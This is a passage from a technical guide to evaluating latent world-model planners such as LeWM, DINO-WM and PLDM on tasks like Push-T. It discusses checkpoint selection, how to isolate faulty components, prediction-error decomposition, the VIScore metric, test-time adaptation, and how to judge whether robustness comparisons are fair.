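The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss may not plan best, even when the loss is measured correctly. Cheung and He trained LeWM on Push-T for five extra epochs with three training seeds, saving a checkpoint after each epoch. One-step error fell steadily over the five epochs, while success stayed at about 94 percent. Across the 15 checkpoints, the correlation between error and success was −0.01. The checkpoints covered a narrow range of error, so a model with much higher error might still have planned worse.

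In another experiment, choosing by validation loss did no harm. *Zhengrong* (2026) trained world models on four tasks, with two seeds each, and compared the epoch with the lowest validation loss to the final, twentieth epoch. They were the same epoch in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the rule chose epoch 19, and that model reached more goals out of 300 than the final one did, three more in one run and six more in the other. Because the two choices differed so little, the experiment is a weak test of the rule, but it suggests that using the final epoch would have been fine.

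Choosing a checkpoint by planning success is more direct, but it needs separate episodes, just as solver tuning does, because the best of many scores is partly luck. Training several seeds and keeping the best creates the same bias, and may also bring little benefit. When Lu and colleagues chose the best of three seeds on development data, that seed selected better actions than a typical seed in only 10 of 18 configurations on the test data.

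For a test of robustness, the following rules keep the shifted results from influencing the choice:

- Divide the episodes into training, development and test sets before training. If development includes changed conditions, use different ones from the test, such as green backgrounds for development and red ones for the test.
- Write down how to choose the checkpoint. The final epoch is a reasonable default, and success on development episodes is better if there are enough of them.
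- Give every method the same number of checkpoints and solver settings to choose from, and use the same development episodes.
- Apply the rule separately to each training seed and report every seed, including those that planned badly.
- Use the chosen checkpoint and solver settings for both the control and all the shifts. Choosing a new checkpoint for each colour would hide the loss of performance that the test is supposed to measure.
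- Run the test set only after fixing these choices. If the results expose a bug, correct it for every method, disclose the first results and draw new test episodes.

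## Finding which component failed

A low success rate shows that a planner fails, but not which part to repair. Training a better predictor won't help if the solver keeps missing plans that the model already rates highly. A longer search can return worse plans if the model rates bad plans highly. To find the fault, an evaluator can replace one component at a time with something more reliable, or compare each component's output with what happens in the simulator.

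### Five tests in order

| Question | Substitution or measurement | What a bad result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent reach the goal? | Replay the recorded actions, or run a controller that knows the true state | The task may be impossible within the budget |
| Does the encoder keep the state that the task needs? | Read positions and angles from the latent states of the frames used in planning | The information is missing or hard to extract |
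| Does the latent cost track real progress? | Carry out many candidate plans, encode the real outcomes, and compare latent with physical distance to the goal | The cost would mislead even a perfect predictor |
| Does the predictor rank actions correctly? | Score the same candidates from their predicted outcomes | Prediction errors spoil a ranking that the cost would get right |
| Does the solver find low-cost plans? | Compare the predicted cost of its plan with that of recorded actions that reached the goal | The search missed a plan that the model rates as better |

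The cost function should be tested before the predictor because it ranks the predicted outcomes. If it also misranks real outcomes, a bad ranking of predicted outcomes does not show that the predictor is at fault. All five tests should use the conditions in which the planner failed.

The solver test is simplest when the goal lies within the planning horizon, because the recorded actions then form a complete plan. Suppose their predicted cost is 4. If the solver returns a plan with a predicted cost of 7, it missed a better plan, and trying more candidates or another solver may help. If it returns a plan with a predicted cost of 1 that fails in the simulator, the search worked, and the fault is in the predictor or the cost function.

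Planning can also fail because the planner scores the wrong predicted state. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang studied planners that score a plan at the end of the horizon but carry out only its first part. Scoring the predicted state at the end of that first part fixed planning on Push-T and TwoRoom. This mismatch can't explain failures in the stable-worldmodel experiments on Push-T, where the agent carried out the whole plan before replanning.

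Several components may be faulty at once, so the tests are worth repeating after each repair. With Singh's new cost function, the corrected checkpoint reached nearly all the distant goals on TwoRoom, but the released weights still missed most of them.

### Why a position readout cannot clear the planner

A linear readout can recover the agent's position from a latent state even when position hardly affects the planner's cost. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, $(0.1x, u)$, where $x$ is the agent's position and $u$ describes something irrelevant to the task. A readout that multiplies the first number by 10 and ignores the second recovers the position with an $R^2$ of 1. The latent cost, however, adds the squared errors in both numbers with equal weight. A plan that ends at the right position with $u$ off by 2 has a latent cost of 4, while a plan that ends 10 units away with the right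 $u$ has a latent cost of 1, so the solver picks the plan that ends in the wrong place.

In *Beyond Euclidean Proximity*, Li, Wang and Liu (2026) argue that a trained model's latent states can contain the information needed for control while the distance to the goal reflects the wrong information. Min and colleagues describe an audit from that line of work in which the latent directions that encode position contributed little to the final distance on TwoRoom.

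A readout of encoded frames also does not test the predictor or solver. If the evaluator fits and scores the readout on familiar frames, it can miss an encoder failure under changed conditions, as happened with Singh's accidental change of renderer.

Readout scores also depend on how the evaluator computes them. In Singh's training logs, the scores for a set of encoders ranged from 0.9305 to 0.9974, but they differed by at most 0.0006 when Singh scored all the encoders on the same frames with the same method. A low linear score does not prove that the information is missing, because the encoder may store it in a nonlinear form. Evaluators can check for this by training a small neural network as a second readout.

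### Ranking the same plans by predicted and real outcomes

Min and colleagues ran a ranking test that can separate faults in the cost from faults in the predictor. For each start, they took 300 candidate plans from the last round of LeWM's CEM search and ranked them by latent distance to the goal, once using the predicted outcomes and once using the encoded real outcomes. They then compared both rankings with the physical error at the end of each plan. The table gives LeWM's average Spearman correlations over 64 starts per task, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

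| Task | Predicted outcomes | Real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| TwoRoom | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Reacher | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| Cube | 0.02 | 0.03 |

On Reacher, latent distance ranks the real outcomes almost perfectly, so the predictor causes most of the loss in ranking accuracy. On Push-T, the predictor causes much of the loss, but latent distance also ranks the real outcomes imperfectly. On Cube, the ranking is close to chance even with real outcomes, so a perfect predictor would not improve it. Four other kinds of world model had the same problem on Cube.

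These correlations can make a planner look worse than it is. LeWM reached 86 percent of TwoRoom goals in the same study, despite a correlation of 0.06. By the last round, CEM has discarded most of the clearly bad plans, so the test compares candidates that differ only slightly. For a planner that fails outright, an evaluator should also rank candidates from the first round, because the search may already be going wrong there.

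Missing input can also make a good predictor look bad. When Min and colleagues gave PLDM all the real frames available from before each Reacher start, up to its usual context length, its correlation for predicted outcomes rose from 0.44 to 0.72. The evaluator should therefore check which frames the model receives as context before retraining anything.

### Splitting error into shared and action-specific parts

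Min and colleagues also asked which part of the prediction error damages the ranking. For $K$ candidate plans from the same start, let $p_j$ be the predicted outcome of plan $j$, $z_j$ the encoding of its real outcome, and $e_j = p_j - z_j$ the error. The average error $\bar e$ is the part that all the candidates share, and $e_j - \bar e$ is the part specific to plan $j$. Then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \lVert e_j\rVert^2 \;=\; \underbrace{\lVert \bar e\rVert^2}_{\text{shared}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \lVert e_j-\bar e\rVert^2}_{\text{action-specific}}.$$

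Expanding the square also produces a cross term, $2\langle \bar e, \frac{1}{K}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)\rangle$, but this is zero because deviations from an average sum to zero.

Suppose two plans, left and right, have real outcomes $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$, and the goal is $(4,0)$. The model predicts $(3,10)$ and $(1,10)$, so its errors are $(3,10)$ and $(-3,10)$. The average of these, $(0,10)$, is the shared error. Subtracting it leaves the action-specific errors, $(3,0)$ and $(-3,0)$. The MSE of 109 is therefore 100 from shared error plus 9 from action-specific error. The next table shows the effect of removing each part.

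| | Left: outcome, cost | Right: outcome, cost | Solver picks | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes | (0, 0), 16 | (4, 0), 0 | right | 0 |
| Predictions | (3, 10), 101 | (1, 10), 109 | left | 109 |
| Without shared error | (3, 0), 1 | (1, 0), 9 | left | 9 |
| Without action-specific error | (0, 10), 116 | (4, 10), 100 | right | 100 |

Removing the shared error eliminates 92 percent of the MSE, but the planner still makes the wrong choice. Removing the much smaller action-specific error corrects it.

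Shared error is harmless here because it is perpendicular to the difference between the two predictions. In general, a shared error $\bar e$ changes the cost difference between plans $i$ and $j$ by $2\langle \bar e, p_i - p_j\rangle$. With a shared error of $(10,0)$ and no action-specific error, the predictions would be $(10,0)$ and $(14,0)$, with costs of 36 and 100, and the solver would wrongly go left. Whether shared error matters therefore depends on its direction as well as its size.

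Min and colleagues tested both corrections on PLDM, DINO-WM, the recurrent world model DreamerV3, and PreJEPA, which trains a predictor on frozen DINOv2 features. They tested each model on four tasks, for 16 combinations in total. Each task had 256 new starts, and each start had 300 candidates, again taken from LeWM's last search round.

Shared error was larger than action-specific error in 14 of the 16 combinations. In six of those 14, removing only the action-specific error left more MSE but gave a better ranking and a better top 30 than removing only the shared error. Removing only the shared error had no established advantage for the ranking or the top 30 in any combination.

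Both corrections use the real outcomes, so a planner could not apply them while acting. The action-specific correction also supplies information about each of the 300 candidates, while the shared correction supplies a single vector. The comparison therefore shows which error harms the ranking more, not which would be easier to fix.

Two other results limit how far the finding generalises. In a separate LeWM experiment, after each correction the agent carried out the average of the 30 best plans, and removing shared error worked better on Push-T and Reacher. The shares of error also depend on the candidate plans. With four separately sampled plans per start, action-specific error was the larger part in 15 of the 16 combinations. Plans from the last CEM round resemble one another, so their errors are probably similar too.

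### Training against action-specific error

If action-specific error leads the solver to poor plans, training to reduce it might improve planning. Min and colleagues froze LeWM's encoder and fine-tuned its prediction modules with six training objectives on four tasks, using three seeds each (72 runs). One objective was ordinary squared error, and the others added or substituted terms for features such as the direction of the differences between actions. They then used CEM to plan with the original checkpoints and with models trained on three of the objectives, on 256 episodes per task (1,024 in total).

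In the CEM test, neither of the two added objectives was shown to beat squared-error fine-tuning on any task. On Reacher, an objective based on changes between successive latent states lowered normalised action-specific error by 8.4 percent over five predictor steps. Success changed by −2.3 points, with an interval from −8.1 to 3.5, so the experiment rules out a large gain but not a small one.

On Push-T, fine-tuning with squared error alone lowered success from 89.1 to 82.4 percent, so a comparison with only the original checkpoint would have made the new terms look harmful.

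A model can also reduce action-specific error without learning what the actions do. Let $g$ be the size of the predicted differences between plans relative to the real ones, and $c$ the cosine of the angle between them. The normalised action-specific error is

$$Q = 1 + g^2 - 2gc.$$

If $c$ stays at 0.5, halving $g$ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the error $Q$ from 1 to 0.75 without improving the directions. On Push-T, squared-error fine-tuning lowered $g$ from 0.71 to 0.25 over 20 predictor steps, with no established improvement in direction. Evaluators should therefore report $g$ and $c$ alongside the error, and still test whether planning improves.

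### VIScore as a cheap substitute

Running the full set of tests on hundreds of checkpoints would take a long time. Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026), in *VIScore*, proposed a score that takes about seven seconds per checkpoint and needs no simulator. It multiplies three factors, each between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{VIScore} = \underbrace{\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{d_{\text{tol}}}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma_{\text{roll}}}\right)}_{\text{veracity}} \cdot \underbrace{\min\!\left(\frac{m}{82},1\right)}_{\text{influence}} \cdot \underbrace{(1-\hat p)}_{\text{sobriety}}.$$

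- Veracity compares the predictor's error over five steps, $\sigma_{\text{roll}}$, with $d_{\text{tol}}$, the latent distance that corresponds to the task's success threshold. It is 0.68 when the error is half the threshold distance and 0.38 when they are equal.
- Influence measures how strongly actions change the predicted outcome compared with the predictor's own error. The quantity $m$ is called empowerment, and the factor stops rising once $m$ reaches 82.
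- Sobriety tests whether search exploits the model's errors. Wu and colleagues take 64 recorded action sequences and set the state that each one reached as its goal. A small CEM search then looks for other actions with a lower predicted cost. The share of cases in which it finds them is $\hat p$.

The *VIScore* model card from Wu and colleagues gives a pooled correlation with success of 0.90, compared with 0.82 for raw empowerment. Neither figure matches the pooled results in their paper, perhaps because an earlier version grouped the checkpoints differently. The paper reports these Spearman correlations:

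| Checkpoints | Number | VIScore | Raw empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used to set the score's constants | 137 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| From separate training runs | 103 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| From four other methods | 23 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| From a new maze task | 20 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The first two groups contain LeWM and a variant with a different regulariser, both trained on Push-T, Reacher and TwoRoom. The four other methods, which include a version of DINO-WM, used the same three tasks. All the maze checkpoints come from two training runs, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independently trained checkpoints would.

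Most of VIScore's lead over empowerment comes from pooling checkpoints from different tasks. Among the 103 checkpoints from separate runs, VIScore's correlations were 0.84 within Push-T, 0.72 within Reacher and 0.83 within TwoRoom, while empowerment's were 0.73, 0.82 and 0.86. VIScore is better for comparing checkpoints across tasks, but empowerment may work just as well for picking a checkpoint for a single task.

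The pooled figures exclude Cube. VIScore's correlation on Cube was −0.29 in the first group, but the success rates varied no more than sampling error would explain, so no score could have ranked them reliably. Wu and colleagues also note that success on Cube depends on whether the gripper closes on the block, which none of the three factors measures.

VIScore has not been shown to predict planning success under changed appearance or physics. Wu and colleagues tested planning with six new object shapes on Push-T, but did not report how well VIScore predicted success there. Because the score uses a fixed sample of training data, changing the background at test time would not change it, even if the planner stopped working. Someone could compute it from frames of the changed scene instead, but would need to test again whether it correlates with success.

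Changing the solver can also weaken the correlation. Wu and colleagues ran the same 36 checkpoints with six solvers, recalculating sobriety with a matching search. The pooled correlation was 0.81 with CEM, 0.51 with predictive sampling, and 0.12 with gradient descent from a single starting plan. Success with predictive sampling was 41 points lower than with CEM on Push-T, but only about 4 points lower on Reacher and 3 on TwoRoom, which changed the tasks' success rates relative to one another. Within each task, the correlation stayed positive for every solver, ranging from 0.29 to 0.91.

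Decision-relevant prediction error had a similar problem. It ranked models with artificial noise well but failed to rank trained networks. Before relying on any substitute score under a new solver or shift, the evaluator should run full planning tests on checkpoints of varied quality from several training runs and check how well the score correlates with planning performance within each task.

VIScore is most useful for discarding collapsed or badly undertrained checkpoints before a full evaluation. It saves little time on a single model. According to Wu and colleagues, a 50-episode planning run takes at least 20 times as long as computing VIScore, but that is still only a few minutes with a fast planner.

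### Adaptation as an intervention

Updating a model during a test can show whether its predictor limits planning under changed conditions. Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, compared two ways of doing this with a frozen model. AdaJEPA, which Ying Wang and colleagues introduced in 2026, trains on the agent's latest transitions each time it replans, to reduce prediction error. OpTTA adds a planning term:

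$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{pred}} + \alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{plan}}.$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{plan}}$ is the average predicted cost of the solver's latest candidates, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. OpTTA keeps the candidate actions fixed and changes the predictor so that it predicts they will end nearer the goal, which makes the model optimistic. If an optimistic plan fails, the result is new data that can correct the model through the prediction term.

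Both methods used the same solver, episodes and learning schedule, updated the same weights, and restored the original weights after each episode. The table gives success rates in percent when only the predictor could change. Temporal straightening is a world model that learns to make latent trajectories straighter.

| Model and shift | Frozen | AdaJEPA | OpTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, Push-T images | 58.5 | 62.4 | 68.5 |
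| LeWM, Reacher images | 52.8 | 60.3 | 70.8 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom images | 61.0 | 57.6 | 57.2 |
| DINO-WM, Push-T images | 45.3 | 57.1 | 58.8 |
| Temporal straightening, Push-T images | 47.8 | 58.3 | 74.0 |
| Temporal straightening, Push-T colours | 38.1 | 40.8 | 55.2 |
| Temporal straightening, new object shapes | 34.7 | 55.2 | 58.3 |
| Temporal straightening, maze physics | 85.6 | 87.6 | 89.2 |

The image shifts cover seven corruptions, including blur, noise and darkening. On average, AdaJEPA gained 6.9 points over the frozen model and OpTTA gained 13.5. When the encoder could also change, the gains were 7.5 and 13.5. That comparison excludes DINO-WM, whose encoder stays frozen. The small difference does not rule out the encoder as the source of failure, because the update changed only its final projection layers.

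The gains also do not show that adaptation repaired the damage from the shift. LeWM with OpTTA gained 10.0 points on corrupted Push-T images but 12.0 on normal ones, so adaptation may have fixed an existing weakness. On Reacher it gained 18.0 points under corruption and 1.6 under normal conditions, but the frozen model already reached 98.4 percent of goals under normal conditions, which left little room to improve. An adaptation study therefore needs to test each method under normal conditions as a control.

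OpTTA succeeded more often than AdaJEPA without consistently lower prediction error on the transitions the agent experienced. In one Reacher condition, its model was more accurate than AdaJEPA's on a successful trajectory that the agent had never followed, but on Push-T the two were about equal. When Mete and colleagues reversed the planning term to make the model pessimistic, success fell below AdaJEPA's in both test conditions. This supports their claim that optimism causes the improvement, but it also means OpTTA changes how the agent explores as well as how well the model predicts. AdaJEPA is therefore a more direct test of whether the predictor caused the failure. If AdaJEPA does not improve performance, the predictor could still be the cause, because the agent may never try the actions that would correct it.

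OpTTA's lead over AdaJEPA can also depend on which weights the methods update. On darkened Push-T images, updating the predictor's last block gave 44.7 percent success with AdaJEPA and 76.0 percent with OpTTA. Updating the first block instead gave 68.7 and 72.7 percent, which cut the gap from 31 points to 4.

Mete and colleagues chose the severity of the shifts separately for each checkpoint, using only the frozen model. Their results can be used to compare the frozen, AdaJEPA and OpTTA versions of a checkpoint, which were all tested on the same images, but not to compare different checkpoints. Suppose one model drops to 50 percent success when images lose 80 percent of their brightness, and another when they lose 30 percent. If each is tested at its own level, both score 50 percent, although the first tolerates far more darkening. For the same reason, LeWM's 58.5 percent and DINO-WM's 45.3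 percent on corrupted Push-T images do not show that LeWM is more robust. Comparing the models would require testing both at the same severities and plotting success against severity.

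## Judging whether a comparison is fair

In February 2026, Maes and colleagues varied thirteen factors of the Push-T scene one at a time, including background colour, agent size and block shape, and measured how often DINO-WM still reached its goals. Success was between 4 and 20 percent for every factor, while their table lists 94 percent for no variation. They conclude that the model has limited robustness to unseen variations, and a reader of the table would estimate the loss at 74 percentage points or more.

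That interpretation is correct only if the two sets of runs differed in the factor alone. Their starts and goals probably also came from different sources.

### The mismatched control

According to the text of the February paper, the 94 percent comes from expert trajectories. The table does not label the trajectory source of the factor scores. (ICLR, a machine-learning conference, published the work by Maes and colleagues as a "Tiny Paper", a short format, which may be why the label is missing.)

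In May, Maes and colleagues published a larger table with the same thirteen factors and three planners. All thirteen of DINO-WM's factor scores are identical to those from February. According to the caption, the scores were measured on random-policy trajectories. The success rate without variation is now 20 percent.

| DINO-WM on Push-T | Trajectory source | Success |
|---|---|---|
| February, no variation, in the table | Expert | 94% |
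| February, no variation, in the text only | Random policy | 12% |
| May, no variation, familiar conditions | Expert | 92% |
| May, no variation, factor table | Random policy | 20% |
| Both papers, one factor changed | Random policy, by the May caption | 4–20%, average 12.9% |

New runs would be very unlikely to reproduce thirteen scores exactly, so both tables most likely report the same experiments. If so, the February table listed random-policy scores alongside an expert control. Neither paper states this. It is an inference from the matching numbers and the May caption.

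On this inference, most of the apparent fall came from the trajectory source. The score drops 81 points, from 94 percent to the factor average of 12.9 percent. Switching to random-policy trajectories, with the scene unchanged, accounts for 74 of those points, which leaves 7 for the factors. If the control is instead the 12 percent from the February text, the factor average shows no fall, and nine of the thirteen factor scores are at or above the control.

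This result does not show that DINO-WM tolerates a new background. A planner with a 20 percent success rate has little room to fall, and a red background might have done just as much damage on expert trajectories, where DINO-WM starts above 90 percent. Neither paper reports that experiment. The inference would also fail if someone had copied February scores from expert trajectories into one column of the May table, whose caption says the runs use a random policy. The list of episodes would show whether that happened.

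The unchanged random-policy score is 12 percent in one paper and 20 percent in the other, and neither paper explains the difference. If both scores come from 50 episodes, they represent 6 and 10 successes, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 40 percent of the time. The papers may also have used different weights.

### LeWM and PLDM against a matched control

The May table also covers LeWM and PLDM, and its control and factor scores use trajectories from the same source. The anchor is the green marker that shows the target position. All figures are success rates in percent.

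| Changed factor | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
| Anchor colour | 14 | 10 | 20 |
| Agent colour | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Block colour | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Background colour | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Anchor size | 26 | 18 | 14 |
| Agent size | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Block size | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Anchor angle | 20 | 24 | 12 |
| Agent angle | 14 | 22 | 12 |
| Anchor position | 32 | 18 | 4 |
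| Agent shape | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Block shape | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| Agent velocity | 16 | 16 | 14 |

LeWM drops from 50.8 percent to between 6 and 32 percent, depending on the factor, and PLDM to between 6 and 52 percent. Both average 18.6 percent over the thirteen factors, a loss of about 32 points. The agent's shape is the only factor that did not lower PLDM's score, although a sample this small could hide a drop of up to about 14 points.

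We need the number of episodes to judge whether chance could explain the other falls, but Maes and colleagues do not give it for this table. All 39 factor scores are even whole numbers. Fifty episodes would produce this pattern, since each would be worth two points, whereas 100 episodes should have produced odd numbers about half the time. The 50.8 percent cannot come from 50 episodes. It fits 130 successes in 256, and the controls may well come from the prediction-error experiment, which ran 256 random-policy trajectories for the same two planners. But 50.8 percent also fits 127 in 250, and DINO-WM's 20.0 percent fits 10 in 50 and no count out of 256, so the number of control episodes remains a guess.

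If the counts are 50 and 256, all thirteen of LeWM's falls and twelve of PLDM's are larger than chance would explain, even after Holm's correction for 26 tests. The smallest, LeWM's fall to 32 percent when the anchor moves, only just passes. (Maes and colleagues single out the anchor's position as a change that drastically reduces success for every planner, but it gave LeWM its best score of the thirteen.)

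LeWM and PLDM have exactly the same control score in the table, which is worth checking against the raw results. Two planners with equal true success rates, tested on separate samples of 256 episodes, would reach the same number of goals only about 4 percent of the time. The match may be a coincidence, or someone may have copied a value into the wrong column.

The drop in success when the agent's angle changes is a more serious puzzle. The LeWorldModel paper (Maes et al.) describes the Push-T agent as a blue dot. Turning a round dot changes neither the picture nor the way the dot pushes the block, so it should not affect success. Yet LeWM's success fell from 50.8 to 14 percent, and PLDM's fell to 22 percent. Either the agent in these runs was not round, or the runs that changed a factor also differed from the control in some other way, such as the episodes used or how the simulator reset.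 PLDM's 52 percent success with a new agent shape suggests that the test procedure does not always lower success, but it is odd that PLDM would work with a new shape and not with a rotation.

An evaluator can use a sham change to test whether the procedure for varying a factor lowers scores by itself. A sham change runs the full procedure but keeps the factor at its default value. If success falls below the control level, the procedure is lowering the scores.

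Even with this doubt, there is good evidence that LeWM and PLDM are brittle. The colour-wheel test of LeWM and the solid-squares test of both planners also found steep losses. Both tests increase a change step by step within one procedure, so a fault in the reset could not easily have caused these losses. The size of the loss for any single factor is less certain, because goal images that did not match the changed scene may also have contributed to it.

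### Why DINO-WM's sensitivity is hard to measure

DINO-WM's success rate falls most when the agent's size or the anchor's position changes, from 20 percent to 4 percent in each case. Over 50 episodes per condition, that would be 10 successes against 2, with a p-value of about 0.03. Correcting for thirteen tests requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.004, so none of the thirteen falls is established. The results don't show that DINO-WM is robust to changes of colour either, because the planner was already failing in at least four out of five episodes before the scene was changed.

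It may even have done no better than chance, since some random-policy goals are probably easy to reach by accident or without moving. Neither paper reports how often random actions or doing nothing would succeed on these trajectories. If that rate were around 15 percent, a change of colour could hardly have reduced success.

It would be better to test the factors on held-out expert trajectories, where DINO-WM's control success rate is above 90 percent, than to run more episodes, which would help only a little. The tests could begin with the colours, because changing them leaves every goal reachable.

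### How the order of the planners changed

In the matched controls, with the scene unchanged, the three planners rank differently on expert trajectories than on random-policy trajectories. The May paper does not discuss this result.

| Planner | Expert | Random policy | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 94% | 50.8% | 43.2 points | 46% |
| DINO-WM | 92% | 20% | 72 points | 78% |
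| PLDM | 78% | 50.8% | 27.2 points | 35% |

DINO-WM leads PLDM by 14 points on the familiar test, which uses expert trajectories, but trails it by 31 on the unfamiliar test, which uses random-policy ones. Choosing between them by the familiar test alone would therefore mean choosing the worse planner for the unfamiliar one.

If each score comes from a single evaluation of 50 episodes, DINO-WM's lead over PLDM on expert trajectories could plausibly be due to chance (46 successes against 39, p about 0.09). However, the LeWorldModel paper reports three training runs of each method, which average 92.0 percent for DINO-WM and 78.0 percent for PLDM, with spreads of 1.6 and 5.0 points. The runs share one set of 50 trajectories, so they are stronger evidence that the lead holds across training seeds than that it holds across goals. The gap on random-policy trajectories is far too large to be explained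 by the sample of episodes (p below 0.001), and DINO-WM's score in February was even lower. Maes and colleagues do not say how many training runs the gap is based on.

The cause is unknown. The scene looks the same in both tests, so DINO-WM may not have benefited from an encoder that learned from a much wider range of images than the other two. The tests differ in how the agent and the block are arranged and how they move, and all three predictors learned about that from the same expert recordings. Running Min and colleagues' ranking test from random-policy starts would show whether DINO-WM's predictor or its cost function is at fault.

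Taking goals from a random policy instead of an expert may also change how difficult they are. Maes and colleagues kept the goal offset at 25 steps, but the two policies may move the block very different distances in that time. Any one planner's drop in performance therefore does not measure the effect of unfamiliarity alone. The planners can still be compared fairly with each other if they faced similar samples of random-policy goals.

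### Three measures of lost success

Let $c$ be the success rate in the control condition and $s$ the rate after the change. Then

$$\text{absolute loss} = c - s, \qquad \text{relative loss} = \frac{c-s}{c}.$$

The third common measure is $s$, the final success rate. The three measures can disagree, as the table above shows. By either kind of loss, PLDM does better than LeWM on the new trajectories, but only because its success rate was 16 points lower to begin with. Both planners end at 50.8 percent, so a user who had to plan from random-policy starts would have no reason to prefer PLDM.

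Final success is the right measure for choosing a planner for a known condition, but it can't show whether a change did any harm unless it is compared with a control. DINO-WM's success rate with a new agent colour is 18 percent, only 2 points below its 20 percent in the control.

Absolute loss measures how much a change harms a planner, provided that the control matches. It misleads when planners start from different success rates, because a planner's success rate cannot fall by more than its starting value. The next table applies the measures to the average over the thirteen factors, with three possible controls for DINO-WM.

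| Planner and control | Control | Average under one factor | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, matched | 50.8% | 18.6% | 32.2 points | 63% |
| PLDM, matched | 50.8% | 18.6% | 32.2 points | 63% |
| DINO-WM, matched (May) | 20% | 12.9% | 7.1 points | 35% |
| DINO-WM, random policy (February text) | 12% | 12.9% | −0.9 points | −8% |
| DINO-WM, mismatched (February table) | 94% | 12.9% | 81.1 points | 86% |

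The same thirteen scores make DINO-WM the most fragile of the three planners or the most robust, depending on the control.

Relative loss corrects for different starting levels, but it becomes unstable when the control is low. The 95 percent interval for DINO-WM's 20 percent runs from 11 to 33. Across that interval, its result would range from a relative loss of 61 percent, close to LeWM's, to a relative gain of 15 percent.

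It also counts accidental successes as skill. Suppose, for illustration, that doing nothing reached a share $r$ of 10 percent of the goals in every condition. The loss as a share of the success that planning adds would then be

$$\frac{c-s}{c-r},$$

which is 79 percent for LeWM and 71 percent for DINO-WM. Most of DINO-WM's apparent advantage disappears. The formula is only useful when the control is well above $r$, and if the change alters how easy the goals are, the evaluator has to measure $r$ separately in both conditions.

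It is best to publish $c$, $s$ and $r$ with their episode counts, so that readers can calculate the measure that suits their question. Showing that one planner is more robust than another takes more data than estimating any of these figures, because it compares two losses and so depends on four success rates. With 50 separate episodes for each rate and success near 50 percent, the 95 percent interval for the difference between the two losses is plus or minus about 28 percentage points. Running both planners on the same episodes in both conditions would usually narrow this interval.

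### Baselines that change between publications

A comparison with a published result also depends on which result is used, because the same method can have several published scores. On ordinary Push-T, Zhou and colleagues report 90 percent for DINO-WM with no step limit. With a 50-step budget, the February paper reports 94 percent, the May paper 92 percent, and the online documentation for galilai-group's stable-worldmodel library about 86 percent. For goal-conditioned behavioural cloning, the documentation gives about 60 percent and the May paper 75 percent.

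DINO-WM has scored both 86 and 94 percent, so a new planner that reached 91 percent would beat it or lose to it depending on which score the new planner's developers cited. Chance could account for much of the spread, since the two scores differ by only four episodes in a sample of 50. This is a reason to rerun DINO-WM on the same episodes as the new planner instead of copying an earlier score.

Baselines with the same name may also be trained differently. For the LeWorldModel paper, Maes and colleagues searched 256 settings of PLDM's loss weights on Push-T and kept the one that did best on a held-out set. The weights they list are zero for two of the loss terms, including the one that requires the action to be recoverable from successive states. In the May paper, they write that each baseline's training settings follow the original publication, but PLDM's score is 78 percent, the same as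 in the LeWorldModel paper, so it is unclear which version of PLDM the factor table tests.

The solver can also decide how large a gap looks. In the LeWorldModel paper, Maes and colleagues planned on Push-T with CEM and with three kinds of gradient search:

| Solver | LeWM | PLDM | LeWM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 96.0% | 78.0% | 18.0 points |
| Adam | 84.0% | 80.0% | 4.0 points |
| RMSProp | 67.3% | 49.3% | 18.0 points |
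| Plain gradient descent | 26.0% | 4.7% | 21.3 points |

With Adam, LeWM's lead is smaller than the 7.1-point spread of its own scores. When each model uses its better solver, the lead is 16 points. LeWM is ahead in every row, so the ranking looks sound on these goals, but the 18-point lead applies only when both models use CEM. The results also do not show which solver is better in general, because the paper does not report the number of gradient steps or show that the solvers used equal computation.

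### What common comparisons need

The table lists what each kind of comparison must hold equal, where it usually goes wrong, and what a reader may conclude once the problem is fixed.

| Comparison | What must be equal | Usual fault | Repair | Claim it then supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two world models | Recordings, episodes, step budget, solver, tuning effort | The solver or the tuning suits one model better | Try several solvers and give each model the same number of tuning trials | One model plans better with these solvers on these goals |
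| Two solvers | Weights, cost function, episodes, computation | One solver scores more candidates or has better-chosen settings | Match the computation and tune both on separate episodes | One solver finds better plans with this model |
| Familiar against shifted conditions | Weights, solver, trajectory source, offset, step budget | The control uses different trajectories | Rerun the control on the same starts and goals, and add a sham change | This change costs this planner a stated number of points |
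| Zero-shot against adapted | Starting weights, solver, shifted episodes | Nobody tests the adapted model under normal conditions, or it carries learning over between episodes | Test both versions in both conditions and restore the weights after each episode | Adapting on a stated amount of data raises success by a stated amount |
| Offline against online | Task, observations, rewards, number of training transitions | The online learner gets extra experience or a different task | Train both on the same task and plot success against the number of transitions | Choosing its own actions helps the learner by a stated amount |
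| Own result against a published figure | Weights, episodes, step budget, success rule | The evaluator copies the number from a paper | Run the released weights beside the new model in one harness | The new planner beats the released one in this harness |

TD-MPC2's results show how a comparison in the offline and online row can be unfair. It scored low on Push-T with offline training and earned good rewards on nine other tasks with online training. These results don't show how much online practice helps, because both the tasks and the training differed.

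### A reporting template

The middle column of this template lists what a reader needs to check one claim about robustness. The right column fills it in with the May paper's details for LeWM with a changed background.

| Item | What to report | LeWM, changed background |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One planner, one change, one kind of goal | A new background colour lowers LeWM's success on random-policy goals |
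| World model | Training data, number of training seeds, rule for choosing the checkpoint | Expert recordings released with DINO-WM; seeds and rule not stated |
| Solver | Type, candidates, rounds, horizon, steps before replanning | CEM, 300 candidates, 30 rounds, 25 environment steps, 25 steps |
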